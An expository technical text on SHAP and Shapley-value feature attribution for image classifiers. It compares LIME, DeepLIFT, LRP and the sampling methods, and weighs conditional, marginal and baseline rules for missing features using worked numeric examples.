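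The axioms also apply to v rather than directly to the classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a function y² that ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, x and y are both 5 and the output is 25. If we know that x is 5, we also know that y is 5, so x is not a null player in v even though the function never uses it. The two features split the difference of 22.5 equally and get 11.25 each.

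If y were the only feature, it would get the whole 22.5. The scores therefore depend on which features we include, even if the function ignores some of them. Sundararajan and Najmi also report that linearity fails for the sum y² + x, but this is because they score y² with y as its only feature and the sum with both features. With both features included throughout, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to its score of 13.25 for the sum.

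For the same classifier and photograph, Shapley values also depend on how the person making the explanation divides the image into features. Suppose we cut patch A of the either-patch example in half. If each half is enough to reveal that A is present, there are now three interchangeable features with 0.067 each. The two halves of A together get 0.133, and B drops from 0.1 to 0.067. If neither half reveals anything without the other, B gets 0.133 and the two halves of A share 0.067.

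Sundararajan and Najmi divide features differently, splitting the change in each input into many small steps and treating each step as a feature. For the function (x1 + x2)³, with inputs of 5 and 1 and baselines of 0, the ordinary Shapley values are 170 and 46. As the steps get smaller, the totals for the two inputs approach 180 and 36, which are their Integrated Gradients scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the function's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

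### Reasons to accept or refuse the axioms

The patch-only score, the removal score and the Banzhaf value all satisfy symmetry, linearity, consistency and the null-player axiom, and fail only efficiency. The choice between these scores and the Shapley value therefore depends mainly on whether the scores should add up to the difference in output.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the problem's definition, since the aim is to divide up the whole difference. Having scores that add up to a total also lets us say that a patch accounts for, say, a third of the rise in the probability. But Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the objection for correlated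 features. Both works concern how much a variable helps a model predict across a population, but the same problem arises for a single image. In the either-patch example, A's score of 0.1 is a fair share of the total, but revealing or covering A never changes the expected output by that amount.

Linearity has drawn criticism even within game theory. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes a textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient", and notes that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Sums are easier to interpret for classifiers. If a system averages the probabilities of two networks, linearity means that we can average their SHAP values too. This works only when the SHAP values explain probabilities rather than log-odds, because averaging the probabilities does not average the log-odds.

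Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values suit additive models but are not very informative about others. They describe a case in which each of d features gets f(x)/d, whatever its value. This happens, for instance, when the model multiplies independent features that each average zero. In that model, v is zero until every feature is known, so the features share the output equally. Anyone who rejects linearity for this reason must also reject at least one of efficiency, symmetry and consistency, since Young showed that these three together imply linearity.

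Linearity also limits how classifiers with many labels can be explained. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that if the axioms apply to the full list of outputs at once, each output must be explained separately. The paper suggests relaxing additivity or efficiency to get a joint explanation. Separate SHAP explanations are still connected on the probability scale. Class probabilities always add up to 1, so a patch's scores across all the classes add up to zero.

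Consistency is the easiest of these demands to defend, because it would be odd for a patch's score to fall when the patch contributes more in every context. Young points out that the proof needs only part of it, namely that a player's score depends only on that player's own contributions. But those contributions are changes in v, which depends on the data as well as the classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi report that with conditional expectations, a feature's score can shrink even if the classifier responds more steeply to that feature at every point.

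Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued in 2010 that the axioms together ensure that the scores reflect any effect the features have on the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) disputes this, arguing that the size of a Shapley value does not track a feature's importance. A small example supports the objection. Suppose patches A and B each appear in half of all images, independently, and the classifier's output is 0.1 with neither patch, 0.7 with exactly one and 0.5 with both, so the average output is 0.5. For an image with both patches, learning that A is present raises the expected output by 0.1 if B is unknown and lowers it by 0.1 if B is already known to be present. The same holds for B, so both patches get a SHAP value of zero, although they are the only things the classifier uses.

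## How SHAP puts six earlier methods into one formula

We can use a photograph's SHAP values as a small model of the classifier by adding the scores of the visible patches to the average output. In the either-patch example, this correctly gives 0.7 with both patches hidden and 0.9 with both visible. With one patch visible it gives 0.8, although v is 0.9. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six earlier methods all return explanations of this form, even though they compute their scores in very different ways. They used this to argue that the other methods should adopt Shapley values too.

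### The additive explanation model

For an image divided into M features, the model is

g(z') = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z'_i

Each z'_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ_0 is the output when all features are absent, and φ_i is the amount feature i adds.

The classifier cannot take a row of switches as input, so each method also needs a mapping h_x from switches back to an image. Where a switch is 1, h_x keeps the content of x, and where it is 0, h_x fills the gap by some rule. With four patches, h_x(1, 0, 1, 1) is the original photograph with its second patch filled in. For a row of switches z', the classifier's output f(h_x(z')) is what we have been calling v(S), where S contains the features whose switches are on. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's mapping to leave the absent features blank, and they use the conditional expectation in place of the output.

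The model is linear in the switches, but f need not be linear in the pixels. The model also cannot represent the effect of anything that the switches leave unchanged. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding individual regions does not explain that label, because the tone covers the whole photograph.

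### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which finds the scores by regression. It divides the photograph into superpixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered image. It then chooses the scores that minimise

Σ π(z') · [f(h_x(z')) − g(z')]²

The weight π(z') is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Images closest to the original therefore count most. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits scores for only those K. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for photographs. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

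We can see the effect of the weighting by applying LIME's regression to the either-patch example, where v is 0.7 with nothing known and 0.9 otherwise. Suppose each hidden patch halves the weight, so that the four combinations have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. If we use each combination once and skip the lasso, the best fit has a constant of 0.789 and a score of 0.067 for each patch. These scores are lower than the Shapley values of 0.1 because nearly complete images get more weight, and in those images the other patch is usually still there. The scores also break local accuracy, since they and the constant add up to 0.922, while the classifier's output is 0.9.

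Two interchangeable patches, A and B, can get different scores. If B differs more from grey than A does, hiding B changes the image more and so reduces the image's weight more. For example, if hiding B multiplies the weight by 1/4 and hiding A multiplies it by 1/2, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.067.

LIME's limit of K superpixels can break consistency. Suppose K is 1, superpixel A always adds 0.3 to the output, and superpixel B always adds 0.2. LIME keeps A. If we change the classifier so that B adds 0.4, LIME keeps B instead, and A's score falls from 0.3 to zero even though A still adds 0.3.

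### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT works backwards through the network's layers, so it applies only to neural networks but needs far fewer runs than LIME. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference input, which the user chooses. For handwritten digits, the paper uses an all-black image as the reference because the background is black. DeepLIFT treats a feature as absent when it is set to its reference value.

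For each step in the network, DeepLIFT computes a multiplier, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. In a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. In a step with a single input, such as the ReLU (which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero), the multiplier is the ratio of the two changes. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. To score a pixel, DeepLIFT multiplies together the multipliers along each route from the pixel to the output, adds up the results for all routes, and multiplies the total by the change in the pixel. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference, so local accuracy holds with φ_0 = f(r).

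One example is a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. Like the either-patch classifier, it gives the same output if we remove one input. Its gradient is also zero. But from the reference to the actual input, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of the output change to the input change, 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. This is also each input's Shapley value when absent inputs are set to 0.

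DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does not always produce Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that when a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the rule gives the whole score to the smaller one. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the reference is 0 for both, the rule scores them 0 and 2. Their Shapley values are 1 and 1, because neither input raises the output without the other.

The same network shows how DeepLIFT can break consistency. Suppose the network first halves the input of 3, so that it compares 1.5 with 2. The first input is now the smaller quantity and scores 1.5. Without the halving, adding the first input to the second raises the output by 2 instead of 1.5, yet the first input's score drops to zero. Checking the totals would not expose this, because they are correct in both cases. DeepLIFT's additive model matches the network when all features are present and when all are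 absent, but DeepLIFT never runs the network with only some features present. When the scores are 0 and 2, the additive model predicts an output of 2 with only the second input present, but the actual output is 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also passes scores backwards. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015. It starts with the network's output, called the relevance, and each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

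R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i, w_ij is its weight in neuron j of the next layer, and k runs over all the inputs of neuron j. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activity fixed at zero, so a pixel counts as absent when its value is zero. They cite Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) for this, but that paper, *Not Just A Black Box*, reports only similar results from the two methods when all reference activities are zero. This happens when the reference input and all the biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums) are zero. *Not Just A Black Box* adds that biases are often not zero in practice.

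Biases can change LRP's scores a lot. Suppose a ReLU subtracts 10 from an input of 12, so the output is 2. If we count the bias as an input in the LRP formula, the real input gets 12 and the bias gets −10. If we leave the bias out of the denominator, the real input gets 2, the same score DeepLIFT gives with a reference of zero. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), counting the biases assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 at the front and none to x1 and x2, which DeepLIFT scored at 0.5 each. So for ordinary networks with biases, LRP does not fit the formula as neatly as Lundberg and Lee's description suggests. The network that outputs the smaller of two inputs needs no biases, and there LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT and violates consistency in the same way.

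### Three methods that already used Shapley values

The other three methods start from the Shapley formula and differ in how they find the output without a feature.

Shapley regression values (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) are designed for linear models with correlated inputs. A feature counts as absent if the model was trained without it, so the method requires a separate model for every subset of features. An image with 20 patches would require 1,048,576 networks. If each network were a perfect predictor, it would output the probability of the class given the features it receives, which is also what SHAP's conditional expectation would equal for a perfect classifier. Real networks are not perfect predictors, and a network trained without a patch may learn to use evidence that the original network does not use.

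Lundberg and Lee describe this method as comparing the models' predictions for one input. Covert and colleagues instead list it among the methods that divide up a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. They credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 method with applying the Shapley formula to single predictions of separately trained models.

Shapley sampling values, also from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, don't require retraining. The method keeps the original classifier, replaces absent features with values from the training data, and averages over a random sample of the terms in the Shapley formula. The 2010 version instead drew the replacement values from a uniform distribution over each feature's range.

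In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published quantitative input influence, a broader framework for measuring how much an input or group of inputs influences a decision. Lundberg and Lee include it because one part estimates Shapley values by nearly the same sampling. According to Covert and colleagues, the framework draws a value for each absent feature separately from that feature's own distribution. In an image, neighbouring absent patches would then come from unrelated pictures.

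| Method | An absent feature is | How it finds the scores | Property it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | greyed out | weighted regression on a few superpixels | local accuracy, consistency |
| DeepLIFT | set to its reference value | multipliers passed back through the layers | consistency |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | set to zero, if the network has no biases | relevance passed back through the layers | consistency, and local accuracy if biases take a share |
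| Shapley regression values | left out of a newly trained model | Shapley formula | none |
| Shapley sampling values | filled from the training data | Shapley formula, sampled | none, apart from sampling error |
| Quantitative input influence | drawn from its own distribution, separately from the rest | Shapley formula, sampled | none, apart from sampling error |

Lundberg and Lee say that all six methods satisfy missingness. Sampling error mainly affects local accuracy, because the two sampling methods estimate each feature's score separately and the estimates may not add up exactly.

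### The weighting that turns LIME's regression into Shapley values

LIME's regression looks nothing like an average over orders, but with the right settings it gives the same result. Theorem 2 of Lundberg and Lee's paper states these settings. There is no penalty or limit on the number of features, the error is squared as before, and the weight of a subset with |z'| of the M features present is

π(z') = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z'|) · |z'| · (M − |z'|)]

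C(M, |z'|) is the number of subsets of size |z'|. When no features or all features are present, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must match those two outputs exactly. This fixes φ_0 at v(nothing) and makes the scores add up to f(x) − v(nothing).

In the either-patch example, φ_0 is 0.7 and the scores must add up to 0.2. Each one-patch subset has a weight of 1/(2 · 1 · 1), or 1/2, so we have to minimise

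½(0.7 + φ_A − 0.9)² + ½(0.7 + φ_B − 0.9)²

Giving each patch 0.1 leaves a total error of 0.01, while giving one patch the whole 0.2 would leave 0.02. The equal split gives the smallest possible error, and the two values of 0.1 are the Shapley values.

Fisher's medical case is a better test, because its three facts have different effects. Each of the six subsets with one or two facts has weight 1/3. The three scores must add up to 0.88, so an error in the combined score of two facts means an error of the same size in the score of the third. Each fact therefore has two equally weighted targets, the change when we learn it first and the change when we learn it last. The targets are −0.05 and −0.01 for the absence of a cough, 0.10 and 0.05 for the fever, and 0.86 and 0.83 for the swab. Their midpoints are −0.03, 0.075 and 0.845, which add up to 0.89. Subtracting a third of the excess 0.01 from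 each gives −0.033, 0.072 and 0.842, the same averages we found from the six orders.

With two or three features, all the finite weights are equal. This weighting, called the Shapley kernel, first differs from equal weighting with four features, where subsets of one or three weigh 1/4 and subsets of two weigh 1/8. Suppose v is 1 when the first three of four patches are known and 0 otherwise. If we fixed the total but weighted all the other subsets equally, the first three patches would score 0.3125 each and the irrelevant fourth would score 0.0625. The Shapley kernel gives 1/3 to each of the three and 0 to the fourth. Any weighting that depends only on subset size, combined with a fixed total, gives scores that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but only the Shapley kernel also satisfies the null-player axiom.

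Covert and colleagues show that the same regression with different weightings produces other scores described earlier. The table applies these weightings to the either-patch example, where v is 0.7 when neither patch is known and 0.9 when both are.

| Subsets that count | Resulting score | Constant | Score of A and of B | Model's output with both patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all patches, or all but one | removal score | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
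| no patches, or just one | patch-only score | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| all, with the weight halved per hidden patch | LIME without the lasso | 0.789 | 0.067 | 0.922 |
| all equally | Banzhaf value | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| all, with the Shapley kernel | Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only the last row has both the right starting point and the right end point. The tradeoff is a looser meaning of "local". LIME gives most weight to images that resemble the original, but the Shapley kernel gives an image with one visible patch the same weight as an image with one hidden patch. With 100 patches, the hundred subsets that contain a single patch have a combined weight of 1, while all the subsets of 50 patches have a combined weight of only 0.04. Scores from the Shapley kernel therefore depend heavily on how the classifier handles images in which almost every patch is filled in.

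Lundberg and Lee note that, while preparing their paper, they found a 1988 econometrics result equivalent to this regression. But using it to explain classifiers was new, and this led to Kernel SHAP, which fits the regression to a sample of subsets instead of all 2^M.

### How much the six methods have in common

Having an additive explanation model is a weak requirement. Any list of M numbers, with a constant added, defines a function g of the right form, and Lundberg and Lee's definition does not specify how closely g must match the classifier. Scores from prediction difference analysis would qualify, as would random numbers. The argument for SHAP depends on requiring local accuracy and consistency, along with the symmetry condition that Theorem 1 needs. Theorem 2 is a good reason to change LIME's weighting for someone who wants the scores to add up to the output, but LIME's short list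 may be more useful than a correct total for finding the ten most relevant superpixels.

Lundberg and Lee also connect the methods by how they handle missing features. They start with the conditional expectation E[f(X) | x_S], which is the classifier's average output given the visible features x_S. If the features are independent, we can draw the missing ones without looking at the visible ones, as Shapley sampling values and quantitative input influence do. If the classifier is also linear, we can instead run it once with each missing feature set to its average. Lundberg and Lee place LIME's method of replacing missing pixels under this last simplification, describing the replacement as an average of neighbouring pixels, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as grey. Lundberg and Lee place DeepLIFT there too, if its reference is the average input.

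A deep network is far from linear, so the last step can change the answer completely. Suppose the either-patch classifier first computes two numbers, a and b, which are 1 if patches A and B are present and 0 if not, and then outputs 0.1 + 0.8 · min(1, a + b). For an image with both patches, the output is 0.9. The Shapley values depend on what we put in place of an absent patch:

| Absent means | Output with both absent | Shapley value of A and of B |
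|---|---|---|
| unknown, so we average over all images | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| not in the picture (a and b at 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| at its average (a and b at 0.5) | 0.9 | 0 |

DeepLIFT matches the Shapley values, giving each patch 0.4 with the second reference and zero with the third. Because the two patches are independent, the gap between the first and third rows comes entirely from the assumption of linearity. The second row explains why the output is higher than for a picture without either patch, while the first explains why it is higher than for an average picture, so the second does not approximate the first. Theorem 2 would produce any of the three explanations given the corresponding v.

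Although DeepLIFT's output has the additive form, in one respect it belongs with the gradient methods at least as much as with SHAP. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule amounts to applying Integrated Gradients one layer at a time. For a step with one input, the two agree because the average gradient between the reference and the actual value is the change in output divided by the change in input. For the smaller of 3 and 2, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to the 3 and 2 to the 2, like DeepLIFT and unlike the Shapley value.

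### Sorting methods by the choices behind them

Three years after the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee joined Ian Covert in proposing a different scheme, which doesn't require explanations to be additive. They classify 26 methods that explain a model by removing features, according to how each method removes them, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the results.

In this scheme, the prediction difference analysis of Zintgraf and colleagues differs from SHAP only in making one removal instead of averaging over all subsets. LIME differs from SHAP in both how it removes features and how it summarises the results. A method can also explain the model's error instead of its output. If a patch of water raises the probability of "duck" in a photograph of a boat, its score for that output is positive, but its score for the accuracy of the prediction would normally be negative.

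Because the choices are independent, a researcher can change one and keep the others. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced LIME-G, which changes only LIME's fill, replacing grey with content from a generative network. The experiments used 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images for each photograph. Covert and colleagues systematically combined the choices to produce more than 60 new methods to compare.

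The newer scheme covers 26 methods but leaves out two of the SHAP paper's six, DeepLIFT and LRP. These two pass scores back through the layers and never compute the output for a partly hidden image, so they have no v to describe.

Sarpong and Commey reintroduce those two in their 2026 survey of additive attribution. They sort the methods into four families, based on Shapley values, paths, gradients and perturbations, and describe them by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the image, the distribution of altered images, and the rule for passing scores between layers. Not every choice applies to every method. For example, LRP needs a rule for its layers but has no path, and the opposite is true of Integrated Gradients.

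Sarpong and Commey also tabulate which axioms each method satisfies. Exact Shapley values are consistent, and LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP are not, which agrees with the examples above. Their table also lists exact Shapley values as always giving zero to any feature the model does not use. This is too strong, because the property can fail under conditional expectations, as Sundararajan and Najmi's example showed.

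Their most practical suggestion is to make a series of checks before treating a disagreement between heat maps as a finding. The first is to check that both maps explain the same output and use the same features. The next is to compare the value functions and references, and the last is to measure the sampling error. They also provide a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, along with details such as the random seeds and whether researchers clipped or smoothed the scores for display. In the example with a and b, the scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0 would fail the comparison of value functions. They differ because the methods define "absent" differently, so they don't show which method explained the classifier correctly.

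## Conditional, marginal and baseline rules for missing features

Every score so far depends on what we put in place of the missing patches. To calculate v(S), we keep x_S, the visible content of the image x, and fill in the rest. Most researchers use one of three rules:

- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. We average the classifier's output over images that agree with x on the features in S.
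- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. We take the missing features from an image drawn at random, whether or not they fit x_S, and average the outputs over many draws.
- **Baseline removal:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). We take the missing features from one fixed image b, such as an all-black one, and run the classifier once.

Conditional removal is also called "observational" or "on-manifold", and marginal removal is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold". The manifold is the small part of all possible inputs that is realistic. Baseline removal usually produces inputs outside the manifold too, since few real photographs contain black squares.

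Marginal removal takes all the missing features from the same image, so they still fit one another. Quantitative input influence draws each feature separately, so it loses this fit as well. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that multiplies two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with even odds. The average output is 0.5, but drawing the features separately gives 0.25. When both features are 1, the scores from separate draws therefore add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

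### From the conditional expectation to the average image

As we saw, Lundberg and Lee start from conditional removal and reach the other rules by approximation:

E[f(X) | x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest])

The first step assumes that the features are independent. For pixels, this means seeing the left half of a dog doesn't help predict what is on the right. The average then includes images that combine half a dog with half a bridge or kitchen.

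The second step assumes that the classifier is linear in the missing pixels, so one run with the average fill is enough. But the average of many unrelated photographs is a blur, and a network's output for half a dog beside a blur may be far from its average output for half a dog beside sharp pieces of other photographs. The formula from this step is baseline removal with the average image as the baseline, so the approximation does not justify a black baseline unless the average image is black.

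We can also assume linearity without independence. The conditional expectation then equals f(x_S, E[X_rest | x_S]), so we run the classifier only once, with the missing pixels set to their average given the visible ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses this to calculate conditional SHAP values for linear models. Zhou and Kainz applied the same step to deep networks as a shortcut for prediction difference analysis.

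| Features independent? | Classifier linear? | What we calculate |
|---|---|---|
| not assumed | not assumed | average output over fitting fills (conditional removal) |
| assumed | not assumed | average output over random fills (marginal removal) |
| not assumed | assumed | output for the average fitting fill |
| assumed | assumed | output for the average image in the gap |

Both assumptions are false for a deep network classifying a photograph, because the pixels are not independent and the network is not linear. If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal rules agree for any classifier, so the dispute between them is only about how to handle correlated features.

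### A patch the classifier ignores

Suppose a classifier for "duck" uses only patch A, which shows a duck's head in half of all images. Its output is 0.9 if the head is there and 0.1 if it is not, so its average output is 0.5. Patch C shows water in half of all images, and the head and the water are either both present or both absent in 90 percent of images. Our image has both, so the output is 0.9 and the difference to explain is 0.4.

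The rules give different values of v when we know only that there is water. Conditional removal averages over images with water, 90 percent of which also have a duck, so v is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. Marginal removal pastes the water into random images, half of which have a duck, so v stays at 0.5.

| Rule | v(nothing) | v(A) | v(C) | v(A and C) | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
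| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Baseline with neither duck nor water | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

With conditional removal, the water adds 0.32 if we learn about it first and nothing if we already know about the duck, so it scores 0.16. The duck adds 0.4 if we learn about it first and 0.08 if we already know about the water, so it scores 0.24. The water therefore gets two fifths of the credit, even though it did not affect the output.

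The size of this share depends only on the data. If C matched A half the time, C would carry no information about A and would score zero. If C always matched A, each patch would score 0.2. The share can also be negative. For a duck on dry land, conditional removal gives the missing water −0.16 and the duck 0.56, because dry land makes a duck less likely.

Marginal removal gives the water zero importance, but it requires running the classifier on unusual images. Only 10 percent of real images with water have no duck, compared with half of the spliced images with water. We assumed that our classifier handles the spliced images correctly, but a real network may not have been trained on any like them.

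### The causal case for marginal removal

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal removal is the right rule, not just an approximation. They distinguish the features of the pictured object from the numbers we feed into the program. Ducks and water occur together in the world, but each pixel is a separate input to the program, and we can change one without changing any other. To find the effect of setting some inputs to x_S, we should therefore draw the others from their marginal distribution.

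The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, do(X_S = x_S), which means setting the features to these values instead of observing that they have them. For the inputs of a program, Janzing and colleagues show that

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is marginal removal. It requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not why ducks and water go together. Janzing and colleagues conclude that researchers make SHAP worse when they try to improve it with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

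This is why many papers call marginal removal "interventional", but the word can also refer to an intervention in the outside world, which can change other features too. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) therefore keeps the marginal and interventional distributions separate. Draining a pond also drives away the ducks, whereas editing the water out of a photograph leaves them in place. The causal argument for marginal removal is about edits to the image.

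Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules on linear functions, using artificial data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They defined the correct score as each feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, and marginal removal came closer to it. That product is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear function, so the conditional scores were bound to look worse whenever features were correlated. The experiment shows how much the two rules can differ, but the case for preferring one still depends on the causal argument.

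Rozenfeld (2024) extends that argument in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. With two features, he finds that the conditional scores are the average of the scores from two causal explanations, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. In the duck example, if the water caused the duck to be there, the water would get 0.32 and the duck 0.08. If the duck caused the water to be there, the duck would get all 0.4 and the water nothing. The averages are 0.16 for the water and 0.24 for the duck, as in the table. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation in both directions.

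That conclusion follows only if a score is supposed to measure a causal effect. We can also read 0.82 as what someone should expect after seeing the water, which implies nothing about causes. Rozenfeld's defence of marginal removal is also weaker for images than for tables. He calls its problems practical, blaming sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. Such impossible cases may be a minority in a table, but nearly every fill produces one when we splice photographs.

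Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that marginal removal has become the dominant rule, that SHAP's creators later adopted it for its causal interpretation, and that the most widely used SHAP software applies it. The software's method for decision trees had already changed by the time Janzing and colleagues published their paper. Someone who reads the 2017 definition and then runs the package with its usual settings will therefore get scores for a different v. In the duck example, the water scores 0.16 under the definition and zero under the marginal rule.

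### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the original definition in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Training teaches a network to respond to realistic inputs, so its output for a splice of two images can be almost anything. The average of many such outputs may reflect the network's reaction to splices more than the image we wanted to explain. Behaviour on unrealistic inputs can also hide a model's reliance on a feature.

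Frye and colleagues also question whether "the features a model uses" means much when features are tightly linked. Suppose the water always matched the duck. A classifier that uses only the duck and one that uses only the water would then give the same output for every real image. Marginal removal gives the whole 0.4 to the duck in the first case and to the water in the second. Conditional removal gives each patch 0.2 in both cases, because it uses only images on which the two classifiers agree. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, but someone concerned about how a classifier will handle a duck on dry land would want to know which of the two they had.

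#### The outlier test

Frye and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what made each outlier unusual, to show that marginal removal can give wrong answers. It had 10,000 points with 20 features each. For each normal point, they picked a hidden value of 0 or 1 and made every feature a noisy copy of it. In the 1 percent of points that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard program for detecting outliers, classified every point correctly.

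The right explanation of an outlier is that its first five features do not match the other fifteen, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional removal produced far fewer wrong explanations at every noise level. Poor estimates of the conditional expectation did not affect the comparison, because the researchers had designed the data and could sample from the exact distributions for both rules.

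The splicing caused the errors. Suppose we know ten of the fifteen ordinary features, all close to 0, and fill in the other ten features from a random point. Half the time, that point has a hidden value of 1. The row then has ten 0s and ten 1s, and the forest flags it as an outlier even though we haven't revealed any of the five odd features. The expected output is therefore already high before we reveal them, so they add less to it.

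This is strong evidence that splicing can spoil an explanation, but the error rates are probably close to a worst case, because an outlier detector responds to exactly the kind of mismatch that splicing creates. A network that distinguishes ducks from trucks has no label for mismatched parts and may handle some splices well. The standard of correctness also somewhat favours conditional removal, because it is based on which features break the pattern in the data.

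#### Best guesses and the rules of probability

For a perfect classifier, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the class given only the features in S. Frye and colleagues point out that the scores then describe how much information each feature provides about the label. They checked this on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores for a single model trained on all ten features, but not with the marginal scores.

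Covert and colleagues argue that, for a given data distribution, conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also prove that several other rules approximate it. In the duck example, consistency requires someone who knows only that there is water to guess the average of the guesses they would make after also learning about the duck. Among images with water, that average is 0.82. Marginal removal gives a guess of 0.5, which the person could expect to revise upwards.

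This argument depends on reading v(S) as somebody's best guess, which is how Lundberg and Lee introduced it. For Janzing and colleagues, v(S) is the average result of an experiment on the program, which can be 0.5 without violating the laws of probability. Neither argument refutes the other, because the two sides want v to measure different things.

### Fixed baselines and black pixels

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline rule, partly because a feature's conditional score can fall when an increase in that feature raises the output. In their example, the function is 100x + y, the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common, and (0, 0) never occurs. When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101. But the conditional score of y falls from 16.1 to −7.9, because x is more likely to be 0 when y is 1, and that would lower the output by 100. A reader who saw only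 the scores might think that the function falls as y rises.

They found a similar problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of ten features, but conditional scores based on matching cases were nonzero for the other seven too. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients had the same value for any feature, and all ten features got identical scores. The identical scores come from the matching method, and a better estimate would avoid them. But even a perfect estimate would still give the unused features nonzero scores, as it does for the water.

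For the baseline rule, Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem whose axioms apply to the classifier f as well as to v. A feature that doesn't affect f's output must score zero. Changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its score. If f never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Only the Shapley values for baseline removal satisfy these axioms together with linearity, symmetry and some technical conditions. The theorem assumes the baseline has already been chosen, but choosing it is most of the difficulty with photographs.

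With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel always has a Shapley value of zero, however much the classifier depends on that pixel being black. If pixel i is black in both the input x and the baseline b, replacing it with its baseline value leaves the image unchanged, so v(S with i) = v(S) for every S.

A handwritten 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly by a gap, which is black on a black background. With a black baseline, the gap cannot receive any of the credit for "4". DeepLIFT with an all-black reference has the same limitation, because it multiplies by the change in each pixel, which is zero in the gap. In our first digit example, learning that a pixel was dark lowered the expected output by 0.0375, an effect that the averaging rules can capture but a black baseline cannot. A patch that is only partly black can still get a score, but only from replacing its lighter pixels.

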